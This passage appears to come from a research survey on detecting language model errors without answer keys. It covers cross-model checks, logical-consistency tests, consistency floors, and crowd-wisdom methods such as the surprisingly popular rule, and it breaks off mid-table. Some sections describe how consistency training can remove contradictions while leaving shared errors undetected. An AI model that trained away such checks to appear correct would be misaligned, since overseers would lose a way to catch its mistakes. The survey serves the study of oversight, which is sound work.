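A second model that disagrees with 80 percent of the first model's wrong answers (w) and 20 percent of its right answers (r) has an AUROC of 0.80. A second model with w at 65 percent and r at 5 percent has the same AUROC, although it misses 35 percent of the errors instead of 20 percent. A developer therefore can't choose between the two on AUROC alone.

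When the second model is much more accurate than the first, it also makes more sense to use its answers than to check the first model's answers against them. Gorbett and Jana found that comparing Mistral-7B's answers on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B's detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.96, but Qwen got 90 percent of the problems right and Mistral got 54 percent. A second model is most valuable as a check when it is about as accurate as the first but makes different mistakes.

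Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU the second model only needs to differ from the first, because CMP's AUROC was unrelated to the gap in accuracy between the models. Their data only partly support this. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair they tested. In the two MMLU pairs with nearly equal accuracy, CMP did worse than the first model's entropy. Mistral and OLMo both got 56 percent right, and CMP's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.72 for entropy. CMP beat entropy in two other pairs where the second model led by five or six points, so the second model may need only a small advantage. On TriviaQA with passages, CMP clearly improved as the accuracy gap grew.

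Weaker second models give more encouraging results when they write their own answers. Hamidieh and colleagues improved error detection for Mistral-7B with a second model less than half its size, and for Qwen2.5-32B with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Copies of the first model with weights altered by random noise helped less overall than other developers' models, which suggests that independent training matters. Xue and colleagues also found that weaker models helped, but as they sent more answers to a weaker model, detection first improved and then got worse.

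*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether it helps to have a different model judge an answer. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to medical questions about images, without knowing which model had written them. Some models accept almost anything, and some errors fool almost every model, so the analysis adjusted for both. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the judge had produced it. A second model therefore has an advantage simply because it didn't make the error. The result doesn't show how much more a model from another family would help.

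There is also evidence that a second model can help detect wrong answers. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studies models that translate questions into database queries. GPT-4o, a strong judge, detected wrong queries with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.62 for self-consistency. The gain was smaller when the judge was weaker than the model it was checking, which the paper attributes to the stronger model's subtler errors.

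Agrawal and colleagues show how hard it is to separate the two effects. When small models checked their own samples, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points compared with a majority vote. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked the same samples with the same prompt, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points. But gpt-oss-120b came from another family, was roughly 10 to 30 times larger and was a reasoning model, so any of these differences could explain the change. They also did not test how well gpt-oss-120b could answer the problems itself.

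On this evidence, a large, more accurate second model usually brings the bigger gain, but some of that gain comes simply from using a better model. Differences between the models contributed less in Tan and colleagues' one direct comparison, but they are what allow a weaker model to catch a stronger one's mistakes.

### What each check costs

| Method | Work per answer | Access and labels needed |
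|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty (Hamidieh and colleagues) | Ten answers, shared among five models | Text only, no labels |
| CMP or CME (Gorbett and Jana) | One pass of the second model | Second model's token probabilities, no labels |
| Cross-model probe (Tan and colleagues) | One pass of the second model | Hidden states and labelled errors |
| Two-stage rule (Xue and colleagues) | Ten answers from the first model, and ten from the second on a share p of questions | Text only, with labels to set the thresholds |

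Measuring total uncertainty requires no more text generation than ordinary resampling, but it means running five models. In Hamidieh and colleagues' test, this took 392 seconds instead of 244 on one graphics processor, mostly because each model had to be loaded. On five processors in parallel, it took about 78 seconds.

The two-stage rule adds roughly p × N_v/N_t times the computing that self-consistency uses alone, where p is the fraction of answers the second model checks, and N_v and N_t are the numbers of parameters in the second and first models. If a 70-billion-parameter model checks 40 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, the added computing is four times the original. If the sizes are reversed, it is 4 percent of the original.

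CMP is the easiest method to add to an existing system, provided that the second model's operator reveals the probabilities the model assigns to text it didn't write. Once trained, the probe needs about as much computing as CMP, but training it requires labelled self-consistent errors, so a developer must already have another way to find out which unanimous answers are wrong.

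## Can logical cross-questioning expose a consistent error?

A second model can't expose an error that both models make, so another approach is to ask a different question whose answer is logically tied to the first. A model might say every time that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but also say that the country was already at war at Christmas 1941. Because these answers contradict each other, we can tell without an answer key that at least one is wrong.

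A related question adds information that resampling doesn't, but it helps only if the model's answer contradicts the mistake. If the model also answers that the country was at peace at Christmas 1941, its answers are consistent and the error goes undetected.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test for answers that people can't mark themselves. If questions x₁ to xₙ are related in some way P, then their correct answers y₁ to yₙ must be related in some way Q:

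P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

If a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

One of their tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any person and scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the correct score of a position with no pawns and no castling. Yet Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions.

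Language models did much worse at forecasting. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should sum to 1, but GPT-4's sum was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9 percent of 175 questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's on 52.6 percent. To check for sampling noise, Fluri and colleagues repeated their rephrasing test but asked the identical question four times. Noise accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations, so resampling would not have revealed most of these contradictions.

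*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to factual answers. Its program, MetaQA, has a model write rewordings and negations of its own answer, then asks the model separately whether each one is true. Rejecting a rewording or accepting a negation scores 1, "not sure" scores 0.5, and the average is the suspicion score. When ChatGPT got one legal question wrong, SelfCheckGPT scored the answer at only 0.1 because the repeated samples mostly matched, while MetaQA gave it the maximum score of 1.0.

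On TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions, MetaQA missed more than half of GPT-4o's wrong answers, catching 46 percent compared with 22 percent for SelfCheckGPT. The comparison may overstate MetaQA's advantage, because Yang and colleagues report setting every model's temperature to 0.1, which leaves little variation among the resampled answers that SelfCheckGPT compares.

### The wrong answer may be the new one

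A contradiction can also occur when the original answer is correct. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. One reformulation of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" asks whether it is NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals.

GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9 percent of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3 percent of them. It made at least one mistake in about 139 of the 350 sets, and its original answer was right in about 135 of those, so treating a contradiction as evidence against the original answer would nearly always have been a mistake. The false-alarm rate should be lower on questions that the model often gets wrong. Consistency also depended heavily on the reformulation. The model was 98.7 percent consistent when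 the question was put in the passive voice, but only 72.4 percent consistent when "if P then Q" was replaced with "if not Q then not P". The reasoning model o4-mini handled both well.

Negation is a particular problem for cross-questioning. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are biased towards judging negated statements to be hallucinations. A model may therefore fail a negation check because it handles negation poorly rather than because it holds a false belief.

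### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied this with ten rules for yes-or-no forecasts. They treated a model's probabilities as prices and computed the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

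V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is zero when p and q sum to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6.

They then compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened. Violations of the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) correlated most strongly with the Brier score across models, at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that did better on the negation check tended to be worse forecasters.

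These correlations can help someone choose a forecaster, but they don't identify which forecasts are wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) provides some evidence on individual items. It tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires the chance of an event to equal its average chance over the possible circumstances. Persistent violations were specific to particular items and were a sign of error on those items.

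A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes the negation and rephrasing checks. They also built a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit a chosen rule. The forecasts broke that rule less often, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show why adjustment alone has limited value. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. Moving both to 45 percent removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was already right and is now wrong. (The total squared error over the two forecasts can't increase, because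 the true chances obey the rule, but either forecast can get worse.)

They tried several ways of revising GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Revision | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make them consistent | +4.0% |
| Train a smaller model on past outcomes, GPT-5.1's reasoning and a penalty for inconsistency | −9.3% |
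| The same, without the penalty | −9.7% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |

The first two revisions made the forecasts fully consistent, but one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it. Training with the penalty made the forecasts much more consistent than training without it, but no more accurate. The larger gains in accuracy required both GPT-5.1's reasoning and past outcomes.

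Agreement between answers to equivalent questions can also hide a shared error. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, wrote problems with exactly computable probabilities and asked for each probability in different ways. In one case the true probability was 0.694, and a service called Jev gave 0.84 in one format and 0.97 in another. The 0.13 gap implies an average error of at least 0.065, but the actual average error was 0.21. Across the four systems studied, such disagreement revealed between 11 and 52 percent of the average error. The rest was error that both answers made in the same direction, which comparing them cannot detect.

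### Two models judge a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues extended the contradiction test to pairs of models. Each model judges two opposite claims separately, such as 61 < 72 and 61 > 72. Exactly one of the claims is true, so a model can respond in four ways:

| True claim | False claim | Result | What the verdicts show without an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | Right | One claim accepted |
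| Rejects | Accepts | Flip | One claim accepted |
| Accepts | Accepts | Contradiction | Certain error |
| Rejects | Rejects | Contradiction | Certain error |

A shared error here means that both models accept the false claim. Each can do so either by accepting both claims (A) or by flipping (F). With subscripts for the two models, the shared error rate is therefore

P(A₁ and A₂) + P(A₁ and F₂) + P(F₁ and A₂) + P(F₁ and F₂).

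Only the first term is measurable without an answer key. If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one, whichever it is. None of the other terms can be negative, so

shared error rate ≥ P(A₁ and A₂).

Gorbett and colleagues call this lower bound the consistency floor. Unlike their formula for joint errors, it doesn't require either model's error rate or assume that the models err independently.

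In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the shared error rate is 10 percent. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The floor counts only these six, so it is 6 percent. In the other four, at least one model flips the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

### Why the verdicts can't reveal flips

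Suppose both models accepted only the false claim in those four pairs, both accepted only the true claim in 80 others, and they accepted no claim in common in the remaining 10. Without an answer key, an observer sees six pairs with double contradictions and 84 in which both models accept the same single claim. The observer can't tell from the verdicts which four of those 84 are wrong.

The proof is to change the answer key while keeping every verdict the same. If the key for the four flipped pairs were reversed, the models would be right on all 84. If the key for the other 80 were reversed, they would be wrong on all 84. Any statistic calculated from the verdicts has the same value under every key, so it can't show how many of the 84 are wrong. The verdicts are compatible with a shared error rate anywhere from 6 to 90 percent, and no formula can narrow that range without an assumption about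 which claims are true.

If one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only the false one, the observer can see that the first model contradicts itself. But the second model's verdict would look the same if the claim it accepted were true, so the observer can't conclude that the two models share an error.

Some statistical methods avoid this problem by assuming that models err independently. Gorbett and colleagues used one of them, the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates error rates from patterns of agreement, to estimate a ceiling on shared errors. On film reviews, the measured rate of shared errors exceeded that ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs of models. The method treats agreement as evidence that an answer is right, and shared errors make that evidence less reliable.

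### How many shared errors leave a contradiction?

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They paired the models on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. They could compute the floor on only four of the datasets, because the answers in the fifth, TruthfulQA, don't come in logically opposite pairs.

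They used two methods to determine whether a model accepted a claim. The first checked whether the model's text output gave "yes" a probability above 0.5. The second used probes trained to recognise true claims from the model's hidden states. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average states for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups of states.

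The floor initially seemed to work very well on text outputs, certifying 71 to 98 percent of shared errors, but the models tended to answer yes and so often accepted both claims. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. The table shows the percentage of shared errors certified on each dataset.

| Reading | Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | BoolQ (questions on a passage) | RTE (does one text imply another?) | IMDB (film reviews) |
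|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, original threshold | 98 | 74 | 71 | 85 |
| Text, matched to mass-mean probe | 78 | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| Text, matched to logistic probe | 78 | 36 | 32 | 37 |
| Mass-mean probe | 77 | 5 | 21 | 34 |
| Logistic probe | 48 | 37 | 39 | 37 |

After removing the bias towards yes, the range is 30 to 78 percent for text and 5 to 77 percent for probes. The high figures come mostly from Geometry of Truth, where shared errors were rare. On the other three datasets, the check missed more than half of the shared errors for every reading. For a typical pair of models on these datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both text outputs accepted were false, and contradictions could certify only 2 to 11 percent as false.

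The guarantee also requires the claims in each pair to contradict each other. If both are true, accepting both is right, and the floor counts a shared error that doesn't exist. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from the datasets' own structure, but someone checking new claims would have to write the opposing claims, perhaps with another language model.

### Probes and different model families

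Over all five datasets, with the models accepting equal numbers of claims, the text outputs jointly accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims, and the mass-mean probes jointly accepted 9.1 percent. The overlap was smaller mainly because the probes were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent, while the excess due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percent. The probes had also learned from labelled claims, unlike the text outputs.

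Pairing models from different families helped even less. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they share a family.

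Choosing the least correlated models can backfire. On Geometry of Truth, the least correlated pair shared errors on 4.9 percent of false claims, compared with 0.6 percent for the best pair. The least correlated models were also weaker.

### Ranking the claims that both models accept

Hidden states contain more information than verdicts, so they might help find flips. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' hidden states to separate true from false claims among those both probes accepted. Within a dataset, its average AUROC was 0.82 with mass-mean probes and 0.73 with logistic ones. On datasets left out of its training, the averages fell to 0.64 and 0.66, respectively. With mass-mean probes, the detector did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 such tests.

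This doesn't conflict with the proof about verdicts. The detector learns from labelled examples and only ranks claims by suspicion, so it can't guarantee that any particular claim is wrong, but it can still save a reviewer time. Within a dataset, 31 to 48 percent of the claims it ranked in the most suspect tenth were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent of claims chosen at random.

But the detector did as well when trained on one model's hidden states as on both models', and an ordinary logistic truth probe reached 0.90 on the same claims. A simpler score, based only on how close the less certain probe came to rejecting a claim, reached 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. It required no labels beyond those used to train the probes. When no labels from the subject at hand are available, this score is a better choice than a detector trained on another subject.

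### What happens after consistency training

Training a model to be consistent can remove contradictions without removing errors. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the models shared 10 errors, six of them certified. After training that makes both models accept exactly one claim in every pair, they might both settle on the true claim in three of the six contradictory pairs and on the false claim in the other three. If their other answers don't change, shared errors fall from 10 to seven, but the floor falls from 6 percent to zero because the check no longer finds any of the remaining errors.

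Gorbett and colleagues' probes show part of this effect. They trained some probes on one claim from each pair and others on both claims. Training on both pushes a probe towards consistent answers. On BoolQ, it lowered the share of shared errors that were certified from 62 to 37 percent for logistic probes and from 20 to 5 percent for mass-mean probes. The share in which both probes flipped rose from 12 to 25 percent for logistic probes and from 50 to 73 percent for mass-mean probes.

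Studies that train whole models provide similar evidence. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained models so that their verdict on a full set of rules would fit their verdicts on the individual rules. Qwen3-8B became much more consistent while answering yes to almost every full set. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that average accuracy on MMLU exam questions across 482 training runs was 38.5 percent after both the first and the last pass through the training data. That comparison leaves out any change during the first pass.

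Consistency training can also make a model more accurate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model only for giving similar answers to different wordings of a question, and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose. The paper attributes this to right answers recurring across wordings more often than wrong ones, so that rewarding agreement usually favours the right answer. But the same reward also strengthens a wrong answer that recurs, and the paper acknowledges that its method can produce consistent but wrong outputs.

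Training for accuracy can also reduce contradictions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast better, and the model's violations of most of Paleka and colleagues' rules fell, though its negation consistency got worse. So without an answer key, a developer can't tell from a fall in contradictions whether a model has learned more facts or only made its mistakes consistent with each other.

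One precaution is to keep some consistency rules out of training and use them only for testing. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, large negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but large rephrasing violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Because fixing one kind of inconsistency often leaves others in place, rules that a model hasn't trained on may still expose some of its errors.

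## How can predictions about others' answers correct a mistaken human crowd?

Answers alone can't reveal a false belief that everyone holds consistently. Researchers who study human crowds face this problem whenever most people believe the same wrong thing. One solution is to also ask each person how other people will answer.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, perhaps because they know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in that state, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

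The two groups also make different predictions. People who answer yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, while people who answer no expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, and the actual number falls short. "No" gets more votes than the crowd predicted, so the surprisingly popular rule selects it:

1. Ask each person for an answer, and for a prediction of the share of people who will choose each answer.
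2. Average the predictions.
3. Choose the answer whose share of the votes is higher than the average prediction.

When respondents judged whether Seattle is the capital of Washington (it is Olympia), 68 percent said yes, but on average they predicted that 89 percent would. Because yes was less common than predicted, the rule selects no. The rule can also select the majority answer. Most people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the rule selects yes because they predict fewer yes votes than there are.

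### A model with two possible worlds

Suppose each person gets a private hint about a yes-or-no question. If the true answer is yes, 90 percent of people get a hint that says yes. If the true answer is no, 70 percent still get a hint that says yes. Everyone knows these percentages, starts out thinking the two answers are equally likely, and votes for the answer their hint gives. The majority vote is then yes even when the true answer is no.

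By Bayes' rule, someone with a yes hint puts the probability that yes is true at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent. They therefore predict a yes vote share of 0.5625 × 90 + 0.4375 × 70, or 81.25 percent. Someone with a no hint puts the probability of yes at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent, and predicts a yes vote share of 75 percent.

| True answer | Actual yes votes | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
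|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 0.7 × 81.25 + 0.3 × 75 ≈ 79% | No |
| Yes | 90% | 0.9 × 81.25 + 0.1 × 75 ≈ 81% | Yes |

The rule works because only two vote shares are possible, 70 and 90 percent, and each person's prediction is a weighted average of them. Unless someone is certain of the answer, their prediction falls between the two, while the actual share is either 70 or 90 percent. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states this as a theorem about the order of the four numbers, which here are 70, 75, 81.25 and 90.

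The argument also requires yes votes to be more common when yes is true than when it is false. Prelec and colleagues derive this from how people vote. Given their evidence, yes voters consider yes more probable than no voters do. An outsider who learns that a randomly chosen person voted yes should therefore become more confident in yes, which is justified only if yes votes are more common when yes is true.

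Another way to see the rule is as a change in the share of votes that an answer needs. Let m be the yes share that yes voters predict on average, and n the yes share that no voters predict. If a share s of people vote yes, the average prediction is sm + (1 − s)n, so yes wins when

s > n / (1 − m + n).

In the example, m is 0.8125 and n is 0.75, so yes needs more than 80 percent of the votes instead of more than 50. If both groups expect the same level of agreement with their own answer, the threshold is 50 percent, as in a majority vote. The rule can overturn a majority only if its members expect more agreement with their answer than the minority expects with theirs.

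### Why confidence is not enough

An older remedy for mistaken majorities is to give confident people's votes more weight. Prelec and colleagues show why this can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions that produce the same votes and confidence but have opposite correct answers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if the true answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
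| Yes votes if the true answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| True answer | No | Yes |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in yes | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The prior odds also differ, with people favouring yes by 7 to 5 for Philadelphia and no by 2 to 1 for Columbia before they see any private evidence. An analyst who sees only the votes and confidence ratings can't tell the questions apart, just as someone who only resamples a model can't tell its stable right answers from its stable wrong ones. The predictions distinguish the two questions because they contain information about how people would have voted if the other answer had been true.

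Prelec and colleagues also prove more generally that any set of votes and confidence ratings, even from an infinite crowd, is compatible with any of the possible answers being right.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee for the surprisingly popular rule depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone starts with the same prior and knows how common each hint would be under each answer.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's hint gives no further information about another's.
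- People vote honestly, predict honestly and calculate their predictions correctly.
- The crowd is large enough for the vote shares to match the underlying percentages.

The size of the crowd matters even in the simple example. When the true answer is no, 70 percent of people vote yes on average, but a small group can exceed the 80 percent threshold by chance. With 30 people, the rule is wrong about 12 percent of the time (counting ties as half an error), and with 100 people it is wrong about 1 percent of the time. A majority vote would nearly always be wrong at either size.

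People don't have to calculate their predictions perfectly. Suppose they ignore the less likely answer, so that yes voters predict 90 percent of votes will be yes and no voters predict 70. The average prediction is then 84 percent when the actual yes share is 70, and 88 percent when it is 90, so the rule still gets both cases right. If everyone finds the task too hard and predicts an even split, the rule returns the majority answer.

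A misinformed minority is more dangerous. Suppose 80 percent of people correctly answer yes, while 20 percent believe a conspiracy theory and answer no. Both groups know that the theory is unpopular and predict 90 percent yes votes. "No" then gets 20 percent of the votes, more than the predicted 10 percent, so the rule selects the conspiracy theory. The believers interpret the evidence differently from the others, which breaks the first assumption, but their answers and predictions look exactly like those of experts. Prelec told Scientific American, in *Hive Mind*, that "minorities can be wildly off-bat", but that experts usually know what non-experts will think.

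The rule also can't overturn a unanimous vote, because no prediction can exceed 100 percent, so at least a few people have to give the right answer. If all the available evidence is misleading, the rule can at best find the answer that the evidence supports. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this limit explicit by asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

With more than two options, several answers can get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a different score for each answer k:

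V(k) = vₖ × Σᵢ (pₖᵢ / pᵢₖ),

where vₖ is the share of people who chose k, pₖᵢ is the share that those people predict for answer i, and the sum runs over all the answers, including k itself. The answer with the highest score wins. In the 90/70 example, when the true answer is no, the score for no is 0.3 × (75/18.75 + 1), or 1.5, and the score for yes is 0.7 × (1 + 18.75/75), or about 0.88.

These scores are in the same ratio as the probabilities that the two groups give to the truth, 75 and 44 percent. The formula therefore picks the answer whose voters would be least surprised by the truth, without needing the truth as an input. It works if the voters for each answer give that answer a higher probability than other voters do. In practice, it also needs enough voters for each answer to estimate what they predict.

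In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues extend the approach to recovering a whole ranking, which is harder than picking one answer from a short list.

### Paying people for honest answers

The surprisingly popular rule grew out of the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in *Science* in 2004. Both use the same information, but the rule selects an answer for the group, while the truth serum calculates a payment for each person that gives them a reason to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. A researcher might use the truth serum to ask about opinions, tastes or private behaviour.

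Someone who chooses answer k gets the score

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term, the information score, is positive when the person's answer is more common than predicted. The second term, the prediction score, is a sum over all answers j, where yⱼ is the person's own prediction for answer j. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The positive number α sets how much accurate predictions count.

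People who reason as the model assumes will expect their own honest answer to be surprisingly popular, so trying to pick the surprisingly popular answer leads them to answer honestly. They treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the average person predicts. The table gives the expected information scores in the 90/70 example, using natural logarithms and assuming that everyone else is honest.

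| Person's hint | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| No | −0.07 | 0.12 |

Honesty is the better strategy in both rows, but that guarantee depends on other people being honest too, a large crowd, and a shared prior. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method in several studies, mainly with recognition questions.

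The payments can also protect the surprisingly popular rule from manipulation. Someone who wants "yes" to win could predict a falsely low share of yes votes to make the actual share look more surprising, but under the prediction score this would lower their expected payment.

### The 2017 experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items from four kinds of task:

- **State capitals.** Three groups of 32 to 51 people, mostly students at MIT and Princeton, judged 50 statements that a state's largest city is its capital.
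- **Trivia.** Thirty-nine workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 80 true-or-false statements.
- **Skin lesions.** Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether lesions in photographs were benign or malignant. There were 80 images in all.
- **Art prices.** Twenty graduate students and a group of art professionals, mostly gallery managers, judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000.

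Overall, the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items where people also rated their confidence, it made 36 percent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24 percent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22 percent fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Errors fell by 48 percent on state capitals but by only 14 percent on trivia. The respondents' average predictions help explain this difference. Putting them into the threshold formula gives a rough estimate of how many votes each answer needed.

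| Task | Answer | Share predicted by its supporters | Share predicted by others | Approximate share needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | True | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Trivia | True | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Skin lesions | Malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Art, students | Over $30,000 | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art, professionals | Over $30,000 | 53% | 14% | 23% |

On trivia, the threshold was close to 50 percent, so the rule was almost the same as a majority vote. Prelec and colleagues had chosen the questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half, which left many errors to correct. But most respondents predicted a nearly even split, and such predictions can't show which majorities are mistaken. The thresholds for single questions would differ from these averages.

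Reasonable individual guesses about the art prices can produce a bad group decision. Expensive artworks are rare, so it is sensible to guess that an unfamiliar work is cheap. When everyone does this, the vote counts the same background fact once per person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals had only a 10 percent chance of doing so. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price to about 25 percent.

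State capitals are an unusually favourable test for the surprisingly popular rule. The statements are designed to mislead people who know a state's largest city but not its capital. The largest city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so anyone who answered "false" every time would get 66 percent right. Prelec and colleagues allowed for such imbalances with Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy that corrects for chance, and the rule had the highest kappa in every study.

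These experiments were also small for comparing two voting rules. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies, each with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents. The surprisingly popular rule was significantly better than a majority vote in only 392 studies and never significantly worse, so a single study of this size can easily miss a real advantage.

### Shared information in numerical estimates

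The problem with art prices also affects averages. If everyone has read the same report, an average of their estimates gives that report too much weight, however many people take part. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of other people's average estimate. They use the difference to separate shared from private information, a method they call pivoting.

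Suppose the shared evidence points to a value c, and each person also has private evidence, to which they give a weight w between 0 and 1. In a large crowd, errors in the private evidence cancel out, so it averages to the true value θ. The average estimate is then

f = (1 − w)c + wθ.

To predict other people's average, each person uses their own estimate as their best guess of θ. The average prediction is therefore

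g = (1 − w)c + wf.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives f − g = w(θ − f), and so

θ = f + (f − g)/w.

An analyst usually doesn't know w, but it can't be greater than 1. Minimal pivoting therefore sets w to 1 and returns f + (f − g), which moves the average in the right direction without overshooting. For example, suppose people estimate how many heads a possibly biased coin will give in 100 flips. If the true value is 50, the shared evidence suggests 70 and w is one half, the average estimate is 60 and the average prediction is 65. Minimal pivoting gives 60 + (60 − 65) = 55, which halves the error.

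Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, one with controlled information and two in real-world settings. Overall, minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the simple average. Palley and Soll found that, with biased coins, it helped most when heads and tails were about equally likely, and less when the coin almost always landed the same way.

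The formula also shows why minimal pivoting often corrects too little, since the full correction divides by w. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a larger correction, but this can overshoot if people give most of the weight to their private evidence.

### Giving more weight to people who know more

The surprisingly popular rule counts everyone's vote equally, but people's predictions about others might also help to identify who is well informed. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use these predictions to weight forecasters who have no track record. A forecaster gets more weight the more their own forecast differs from what they expect others to say, because the difference suggests that they have private information.

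*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening et al., 2022) modifies the surprisingly popular rule to use people's confidence as well. In theory, this version always gives more weight to forecasters with better private information, which the original doesn't guarantee. In the paper's experiments, people who were right more often on similar problems had more influence on the result. The new version also beat the original on a set of 500 problems.

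Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, propose dividing people by their answer to a yes-or-no question, then choosing the answer of the group that better predicts the average probability the whole crowd assigns to "true". In their example, two people answer "false" and predict an average of 55 percent, while four people answer "true" and predict 75 percent. The actual average is 60 percent, which is closer to the first group's prediction, so the rule chooses the minority's answer, "false".

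They prove that their rule works in large groups if people who are right also tend to predict others' answers more accurately. That assumption held up well in data from Wilkening and colleagues, in which 89 people judged the 50 statements about state capitals. For 48 of the statements, the people who were right predicted the crowd better on average. Confidence was a less reliable guide, because it was associated with accuracy only when the state's largest city was its capital.

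Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on these statements and on Wilkening and colleagues' 500 statements about school science. The table gives the number of errors.

| Method | Largest city is the capital (17) | Largest city is not the capital (33) | School science (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 24 | 114 |
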